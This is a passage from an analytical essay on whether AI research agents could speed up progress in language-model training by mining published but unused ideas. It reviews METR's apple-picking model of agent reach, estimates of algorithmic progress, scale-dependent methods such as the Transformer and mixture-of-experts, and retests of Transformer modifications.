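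An exchange under Byrnes's post shows how little an outsider can infer about why a model performs well. A commenter, who says that Claude drafted most of the comment, pointed to Gopher, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2021. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and the commenter saw nothing in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained it. Byrnes replied that the data might explain it, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books as the other two groups and far more news. He also thought DeepMind might have had better settings or unpublished methods. Five years after Gopher was trained, nobody in the discussion could say which explanation was right.

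The same uncertainty applies to any published method that seems neglected. A laboratory may be using it quietly, may never have tried it, or may have tried it and dropped it without saying so, since companies have little reason to publish their failures. Some methods that laboratories tested and rejected may still work. Karpathy writes that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to rule an idea out, and that some ideas need several attempts.

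A few companies publish enough to give a partial view of their methods. The commenter lists more than a dozen methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI describe in their reports and that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a compressed form of attention and new ways of sharing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. These reports show that developers keep adding new methods to their models, but contain much less about the methods that the same developers read about and did not use.

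### Changes of paradigm

Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which researchers start doing something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. Christiano's claim about the graduate students has no such exception. Byrnes needs one because he expects language models to be replaced eventually by a new kind of AI that learns without imitating human text and needs much less compute. If people quickly approach the limits of any method they work on, they will do the same with the new one. He therefore expects a sudden leap to superintelligence after such a shift, even though he thinks little efficiency is left to find in the present approach.

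That leap would depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, or at least that nobody has recognised. But a new paradigm can use ideas that have already been published. In 2016 an expert might have judged, perhaps correctly, that the LSTM was close to its limits, but attention, which the Transformer relies on, had been in print since 2014.

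## The case for a one-time gain with each generation of AI

The number of usable ideas in the papers may depend on who is searching them. The third view is that each generation of AI quickly makes the improvements it can, and progress then returns to roughly its old rate until a better model arrives.

Cunningham and Shetty of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, put this view into equations in spring 2026. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A research agent is a language model that proposes changes, runs experiments and acts on the results. They liken it to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People cost more but can reach the whole tree. An apple's height represents how hard the improvement is for an agent to find, not how much it is worth.

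If a robot and a person each pick four apples, the robot takes all of its apples from the bottom of the tree, leaving little there for another robot, while the person takes apples from all over. Most earlier models of AI research use a single number, such as the total efficiency gained so far, and so cannot represent this difference in what is left. Cunningham and Shetty track two numbers, the improvements left within the agent's reach and those left above it.

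### The equations

Let λ be the share of all improvements that the agent can reach. Spending on human work is x_H and spending on the agent is x_A, while r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements that nobody has found yet. The share still to be found is:

remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the lower branches, where spending on the agent and spending on people both help. The second covers the upper branches, where only spending on people helps, so spending more on the agent doesn't change this term.

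As an example, take 100 equally valuable improvements, of which the agent can reach 30, so λ = 0.3. Each $1,000 of human work finds about 1% of everything that remains (r_H = 0.01). Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds about 10% of what remains within its reach (r_A = 0.1). At first, then, $1,000 buys about three improvements from the agent and one from people. The agent's advantage shrinks as it clears the lower branches, and the two become equally productive when spending on the agent reaches:

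x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H) ]

With these numbers, that is 10 × ln(0.027/0.007), or about 13.5, which is $13,500. By then the agent has found 22 improvements. People would have needed about $25,100 to find as many, so using the agent has saved $11,600. From this point on, people find more improvements per dollar. A second $13,500 spent on the agent would yield only about 6 more improvements, while the same money spent on people would yield about 10.

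Human spending does not appear in the second formula because past human work thins out the whole tree evenly, which lowers the returns to agents and people in the same proportion. But past agent work thins out only the bottom, so the next agent of the same kind starts at a disadvantage.

The equations also show how an agent can beat a human record without being able to replace the people who set it. Starting from their best version, the agent can add the easy improvements they missed, but if it starts from an unoptimised version, it improves quickly at first and then stops improving well short of the record.

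### What this means for unused papers

The published training ideas that are easiest for an agent to use are those it can implement from the paper and confirm in a small, cheap run. An idea is harder to use if its gain appears only in large models, or only after someone has redesigned the rest of the training recipe. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to gain relatively little from changes to the main training run, because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect more from methods that get better results out of a finished model, such as better prompts, because agents can test those cheaply.

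Some published ideas take little work to use. METR (2026) had a language model estimate the human effort behind the records in the NanoGPT speedrun. By its estimates, an idea borrowed from elsewhere took about 2 hours of work per 1% of speedup, and an original one took about eight times as long. The figure for borrowed ideas leaves out the work of whoever had the idea, and a stock of published ideas is attractive because that work is already done. But people borrowed most of the easy ideas in the contest's first eight months, and a training recipe that many people have already tuned may have few left.

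When a capable agent first searches the papers, progress should jump by however many unused improvements the agent can reach. Human work then resumes at its old rate, with people again finding 1% of what remains for each $1,000 spent. A more capable agent brings another jump. In the example, suppose people spend $20,000 after the first agent has finished, which leaves 64 improvements to be found. A new agent that can reach 40 of the original 100 then finds 9 more for $9,800 before human work becomes cheaper per improvement again. This jump is less than half as large as the first because the new agent can reach only ten more improvements than the first agent could, and people have already found some of those.

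### Telling a jump from a faster rate

Economists usually model AI's effect on research in one of two other ways, with AI either making human researchers more productive or replacing them. In both cases, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

It can take years to distinguish a one-time gain from a permanent increase in the rate of progress. If training efficiency doubles every year, a one-time 1.5-fold gain brings the total improvement after one year to threefold. A permanent rise from doubling to tripling gives the same total. After three years, the total is 12-fold with the one-time gain and 27-fold with the permanent rise.

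Researchers could distinguish a one-time gain from a permanent rise in productivity sooner by giving one agent a growing budget for a single problem. If the agent's reach is limited, each doubling of the budget will eventually add almost nothing. They could also measure what human work yields before and after the agent's work. If the logarithm of the remaining possible improvement is plotted against human spending, a one-time gain produces two parallel lines, the second lower than the first. If AI has made the researchers permanently more productive, the second line falls more steeply.

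Starting old and new agents from the same point also helps. A new agent may only find the same improvements with fewer resources, and then it has little to add once the old one has finished. A new jump requires an agent that finds improvements the old one could not find however many resources it used. In an overview of such measures, METR (2026) cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gained mainly in reach and reliability. It also cites Folkerts and colleagues, who tested agents on simulated cyber attacks and thought that both reach and efficiency had probably improved.

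To test whether progress across the whole field has accelerated, researchers can fit rival curves to past data and see which one better predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this method and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. However, the acceleration came from reasoning models, which are trained in a new way, so it does not show how much research agents contributed. For optimization problems, the public records collected in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) show no clear change in slope.

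### A week or a month of work

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could add as of March 2026. In their introduction, they estimate about a week of professional work on a frontier algorithm, and in a later passage around a month, "based on a very loose reading of the evidence". They do not explain the difference. The lower figure is close to a judgement they quote from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought an AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on one task.

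Both figures refer to the work of one professional, who makes far less progress in a week or a month than the whole field does. METR estimates that one person needs about 16 hours to speed up NanoGPT by 1%. At that rate, a 40-hour week would yield a 2.5% speedup and a month about 10%.

Much of their support consists of remarks by people who have watched agents work. Karpathy said that the 20 tweaks his agent found for nanochat, after trying about 700, were real gains but not groundbreaking research, at least not yet. Many adjusted constants, and some only changed the random seed, where any gain is luck. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems, that about six hundred remained, and that a few more might be solved when models next improve. Nathan Lambert, whom they also cite, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that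 putting more agents on a problem brings more repetition and waste. These remarks fit the idea of a limited reach, but they fit ordinary diminishing returns equally well, because none comes with a measurement of what the same agents would have found on a larger budget.

METR made that measurement in its July 2026 study of the speedrun. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March, and compared their progress with human work, at about $2,500 per 1% improvement. It looked for the budget at which people catch up with the agent, which it calls the expenditure horizon (about $34,000 in the worked example above). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the runs.

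At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which is well short of a week, let alone a month. The comparison slightly understates the agents' ability, because earlier contributors had already used AI on that recipe and found some of the easy improvements. It also depends heavily on the price of human work. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120.

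METR describes the agents' progress as L-shaped, with fast early gains and then a long flat stretch, as the apple-picking model predicts. But it also found that the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly the same amount. An agent near its limit would gain less with each doubling. The test is therefore good evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence of a ceiling.

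The way people run tests can also create apparent ceilings. joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that agents would do better on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, if simple software let them make many attempts and kept the best, and better still if testers gave agents and people equal budgets. METR's study partly answers this objection, because its agents had large budgets and could score their solutions as often as they liked, yet their gains stayed small. The agents spent 70–90% of the money on experiments, in a setup METR considers inefficient, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speedup.

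Newer models have gone further. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. All of them started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the human record, and none had internet access. In their best runs, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of that gap after a day, Opus 4.8 had closed 16%, and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, had closed 36% and 41%. Cunningham and Shetty would expect such differences between generations. But Fable 5 then continued for more than a week and closed 82% of the gap in total, so its progress lasted longer than their account of a quick gain followed by a plateau would suggest.

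This experiment also comes close to testing how much AI can gain from ideas that are already published. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled methods in the literature. But the company had deliberately started the agents well behind the human record, so their starting point was sure to lack some useful published ideas. Nobody knows how many such ideas are still unused at the frontier.

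### Jumps that run together

If better agents arrive every few months, separate jumps may be impossible to see. Three gains of 15% in a year multiply to a factor of 1.52, enough to turn a yearly doubling into a tripling. Someone who looked only at yearly totals could not distinguish these gains from a permanently faster rate.

Cunningham and Shetty accept this. They expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them. People also use AI to speed up their own work, which the equations leave out. But on their view, if the releases stopped, agents would soon exhaust the gains they could reach, and progress would slow to the human rate. That slowdown would not happen if AI had permanently raised the rate of progress.

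The stock may also refill. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery can open up new improvements for agents, though their equations leave this out. They regard the apple tree as a simplification of a search across hilly ground, where agents are probably good at climbing small hills nearby and worse at finding distant ones. Whenever a person finds a new hill, agents have more to climb. In a small example from Prime Intellect, Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the rest of its recipe had changed, though it had made all the changes itself. Thousands of new papers also add to the stock every year.

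Refilling is a more serious problem for the third view than frequent releases. If every ten human discoveries put three more within an agent's reach, the agent would raise the rate of progress by 30% for as long as people kept making discoveries, even without a better model. The first search of the papers would still produce a jump, but progress would not return to its old rate afterwards.

The improvements themselves could also lead to better agents. In a second version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, each generation's reach depends on how many improvements people and agents have found so far. The jumps can then grow instead of shrinking if enough improvements lie just beyond the current reach. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

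Even without such feedback, laboratories will return to human work only if people can still find improvements that agents can't. Once an agent finds more improvements than people do at every budget, a laboratory has no reason to switch back, and the expenditure horizon no longer exists.

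## How much past progress came from many small ideas

If past progress in training came from hundreds of small published ideas, developers have probably missed others that could together be worth a lot. Neglected small ideas are probably worth less if a few large changes produced most of the progress. Estimates of the overall rate of progress do not show which is true, because most come from fitting a smooth trend to finished models without examining which changes made the models better.

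### Estimating progress from finished models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, including 25 that they tested themselves. They kept about 231 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. To these they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both terms also shrink with time:

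L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here t is the publication date in years from a fixed starting point, and a and b set how quickly methods improve. A later model therefore counts as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Suppose a parameter becomes twice as useful every 24 months and a token every 12 months. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months. The analysis mostly left out the irreducible loss, because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably.

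Their preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold improvement per year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though they warn that they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

They estimate that the Transformer produced a 7.2-fold gain, about 20% of the total. That share is calculated using logarithms because gains multiply. Five successive 7.2-fold gains would produce a total gain of roughly 19,000-fold. The other 80% looks like good evidence that much of the progress came from many small ideas.

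But the fit cannot really show this, because the formula assumes the same rate of improvement every year. A single large change that spread through the field over several years would look like a steady stream of small ones. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, they found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, although they had little data from before then. They also modelled the Transformer as lowering the loss by a fixed percentage, so their model could capture little of any advantage that grows with compute. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time predicted the remaining models about as well.

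Laboratories also choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are, which can bias the fit in either direction. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes both cases. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a laboratory lead the field with less data, the fit overstates algorithmic progress.

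Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. They got an exponent β of about 0.04, but in controlled experiments it is about 0.37. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstate the rate about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole result, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

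### The current yearly rates

Newer estimates are higher, but they also measure more. In December 2025 Epoch AI combined about 40 benchmarks into a single capability score for some 200 models and compared the scores of frontier models with the compute used to train them. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind this figure, checks it by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and reports a very wide range of results. The paper had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

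The highest current estimate comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The researcher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It draws a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute.

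| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Models | Measure of performance | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 2012–2023 | loss on standard texts | excluded |
| Epoch AI | about 6× | frontier models to November 2025 | combined benchmark score | partly captured |
| MIRI | 16–60× | most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | catching up with an existing capability | included |

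Trend lines fitted to a few efficient models can give extreme estimates of progress. Anson Ho's essay on software progress for Epoch AI mentions one estimate of a 30,000-fold gain per year. Estimates also depend on the target accuracy. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

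Catch-up progress also includes distillation from stronger models, which cannot advance the frontier. A figure of 60 times a year is therefore weak evidence of how much a leading laboratory would gain from unused ideas. Even rates that agree may measure different things, as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

A simpler comparison gives a middle estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI compares it with the earlier GPT models and estimates an improvement of two to five times a year. Several-fold yearly progress is plausible, but none of these estimates shows how much each idea contributed.

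### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by measuring individual changes. In small models they got nowhere near it. Everything they tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9. They then added published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens:

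7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This left a factor of about 290 unexplained, so they tested whether some of the gains grow with compute. They trained a standard LSTM, a Transformer resembling the 2017 original and a modern Transformer, each at several sizes. The models ranged from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family, because a good rate for one can be a poor one for another. They found the lowest loss each family reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest.

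The LSTMs' loss fell as compute to the power of −0.067, compared with −0.089 for the older Transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers therefore made the slope much steeper, while changes to Transformers after 2017 had little effect on it.

A small difference in slope matters a great deal over a long range. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of A₁C^(−a₁) above the irreducible level with compute C, and the new method reaches A₂C^(−a₂). To match the old method, the new one needs some smaller amount of compute, C′, for which:

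A₂ · C′^(−a₂) = A₁ · C^(−a₁)

Solving for C′ gives:

C′ = (A₂/A₁)^(1/a₂) · C^(a₁/a₂)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a₂ is larger, the gain grows with compute. With a₁/a₂ = 0.8, for example, it grows as C^0.2, which is a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold rise in compute. A gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP then becomes a gain of 63 at 10²² FLOP, even if nobody improves the method. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents with a ratio of about 0.72, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold rise.

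By this formula, a method that is better at large scale can still do worse than the old one in a small test, because the gain falls below 1 when C is small enough. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, well below the range used for the fits.

The Chinchilla correction depends on scale for a different reason. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer would use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule yields a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. They caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

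### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. Apart from rounding, it is the product of three numbers:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The move from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule accounts for the factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction accounts for the factor of 3.7. Mixture-of-experts models and all the smaller changes account for the factor of 2.6, after an allowance for overlap between them. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together contribute 88% of the total gain (72% and 16%). In a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of about 20.

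The total is much less certain than the share of it that came from the two large changes. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. A summary of that version by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, put the share of the two large changes at 91%, though for the larger training budgets of 2025. If the true difference between the exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer were up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still agreed with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. The two large changes would still make up most of it.

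The range is wide because the largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated from there to about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute. The slopes might change at larger scales, and better settings might help the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. METR's paper on recursive self-improvement says that the experiments show "conclusively" that the usual constant-gain model is wrong. That seems too strong for large models, where the evidence is an extrapolation, though the difference in slope between the small LSTMs and Transformers is clear.

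Gundlach and colleagues say their total falls short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, but the two figures may not cover the same period. They quote the 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, and their total would fall short by a factor of about 28. Better data, better tokenizers or many small ideas that nobody tested could account for the difference.

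Even so, small ideas probably contributed no more than a factor of about 17 over the shorter period, or about 70 over the longer one, which is what they would account for if they filled the entire gap. Their real contribution is probably well below either number, because some of the gap is surely due to data and the estimate of 22,000 may be too high. These were also the ideas that developers chose to adopt, presumably because they were among the best available. To produce the 11.5-fold gain in the earlier example, the 50 unused ideas would therefore have to match or exceed what the adopted small ideas achieved in about a decade. That is possible, but the historical record gives little reason to expect it.

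Even if past progress came mostly from a few large changes, published papers could still contain something valuable. A method that improves faster with scale might have looked mediocre at the size its inventors could afford. Most of the value in unused ideas might then come from one or two important ones among thousands of unimportant ones. Finding them would bring a jump in performance, but adding up small gains would not find them.

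Scale dependence could also limit what a search achieves when compute stops growing. METR illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. METR offers this as an extreme case. Reality probably lies between it and a model in which every improvement helps at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) regards scale dependence as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress.

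### Methods that need large models

Published results support the same conclusion. For *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues estimated each method's gain in compute efficiency using results from papers that introduced it or compared it with a rival. The best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while the first Transformer to match it took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20 times. They estimated overall gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier tokens. They classified all three as dependent on compute. Rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they classified as independent of compute, each had a gain of about 1.7 times.

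Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, wrote that compute-dependent methods produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but he gives no calculation. Multiplying the team's estimates for the three large methods and the two small ones, then taking logarithms, gives 86–89%. This is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues report, but partly by luck, because the two groups disagree about what to count. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a small constant gain rather than a large one that depends on compute.

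Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, with these gains over the baseline:

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

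Both attention methods did better in the larger model, as their classification predicts, but neither caught up with the baseline. The methods that should help equally at every scale lost much of their advantage, and the gain from all three together fell by almost half. Two model sizes are too few to show whether these trends continue. But a small test could mislead a developer, either by making a useful method look harmful or by exaggerating a gain that shrinks in a larger model.

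*Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses DeepSeek-V3 as its main example from a leading system. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on better chips, and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. The paper links the difference to mixture-of-experts layers, a compressed form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. But the two models also used different chips and data, and nobody has separated the contributions. The paper itself calls the comparison confounded.

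DeepSeek-V3 shows how an old idea can become valuable. The idea of a mixture of experts goes back to 1991, and researchers used it in language models in 2017. Large models could benefit only after other researchers worked out how to balance the load between experts and spread the experts over many chips. A literature search in 2016 could have found the 1991 paper, but much of the later gain depended on engineering that did not yet exist.

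### Data and post-training

The most serious objection to these accounts is that they omit much of what laboratories now work on. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, partly because losses on different datasets are not comparable. They also left out post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the measured gains, but also sees signs that new architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning have begun to contribute more.

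Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes separately. They chose a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. To compare models trained on different text, they used scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of the loss. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and dataset together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in all, well below the 44-fold gain that would result from multiplying the separate gains.

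The result is consistent with architecture and optimizers contributing little, at least at this scale. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is around a thousandth of the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues make their main estimate, so gains that depend on large models would hardly show. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the older collection of web pages, probably because the tests rewarded knowledge of ordinary English text.

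Data work gives only limited support to the case for many small ideas. A modern dataset combines many steps for extracting, filtering and sorting text, and researchers have published many of them, but a new dataset usually replaces an old one, so a developer can't multiply the gains from six years of datasets. Most of the datasets in the experiment were also selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better selection can help. Unused filtering methods are still a promising target for automated search. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many such improvements simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

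Post-training is harder to assess because laboratories publish little about how much compute it uses. It matters here because, as Epoch AI points out, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods whose benefits depend on scale cannot easily explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Reasoning models look like another large change, but their training may also include many small improvements, and none of these studies separates the two.

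## Whether published improvements survive retesting

A published gain is useful to other developers only if they can reproduce it in their own code. Researchers test this by adding many methods, one at a time, to the same training recipe and comparing each result with that of the unmodified recipe.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 changes to the Transformer. They used a model of about 223 million parameters, trained most versions on about 34 billion tokens, and tested them on translation, summarising and question answering. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower. The other helpful changes came from people who had worked in the same codebase as the retest, which suggests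 that some gains depend on details of the code.

Narang and colleagues also checked whether their own code or settings explained the poor results. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They then tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They left the settings of nearly all the other methods alone because they thought a useful change should not need much tuning.

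Developers soon adopted the changes that held up under retesting. The SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalization, two of the changes that need the least compute, are now standard, and DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts layers. These ideas therefore no longer count as unused.

### Nineteen newer modifications

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with a newer set of methods. They count 20 modifications, but one entry in their table is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, about as many per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. All runs used the same optimizer settings and training text. The main measure was the average score on 12 tasks, including common-sense questions and reading comprehension.

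The baseline was trained with three random seeds to measure how much its score varies by chance. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline's average, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. The table shows the gains of the first six and the four largest losses, in percentage points.

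| Modification | What it does | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets attention weights below an equal share to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | rescales values before attention but after the feed-forward step | +0.67 | failed to train |
| QK-Norm | rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | rescales values before and after each step | +0.51 | +0.99 |
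| ReLU² | uses a simpler activation function | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | lets some heads suppress tokens for others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| HyperConnections | adds a second, slower path between layers | −2.03 | failed to train |
| AttnRes | replaces shortcut connections with attention over earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | scales attention scores with the length of the text | −6.21 | failed to train |
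| Sigmoid Attention | weights each token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless method will appear to have an effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements.

Even Softpick's gain is less certain than this suggests, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A test that allows for this, using three runs each of Softpick and the baseline, gives a probability of 0.0053 that a gap this large would arise by chance. Multiplying that by 19 gives 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The gain is probably real, since every Softpick run beat every baseline run. HybridNorm had only one run at this size.

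At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked. Zhao and colleagues blame a known weakness of rescaling after the feed-forward step, which lets variation grow as a network gets deeper, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failure, but they kept the recipe fixed.

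Seven promising configurations, including two pairs of modifications, finished training at the larger size, and all beat the baseline by more than they had at the smaller size. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run. If that run did unusually badly by chance, all seven gains are overstated. The gains would also have grown if the modifications help more at larger sizes.

The ranking of the seven methods changed a great deal between the two model sizes. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.27, although the scores in its tables give −0.43. With only seven methods, either figure could easily arise by chance, so one can say only that the smaller test did not visibly predict which method would do best. The two pairs came first and third at 3 billion parameters, but a developer who kept only the methods with a clear gain at 1.2 billion would have discarded both.

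### Gains smaller than the noise

Many papers compare one run of a new method with one run of a baseline. Given the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, two runs of the same method would differ by more than half a point about one time in eleven. If a researcher tries ten variants and reports the best, that result will beat a single baseline run by about 0.3 points on average, even if none of the variants makes a real difference.

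The loss has the same problem. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. By that rule, Softpick's 0.008 reduction in loss from the baseline corresponds to about 6% of the compute, and QK-Norm's 0.012 reduction to about 10%. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different make of chip, its loss changed by 0.015, more than either gain.

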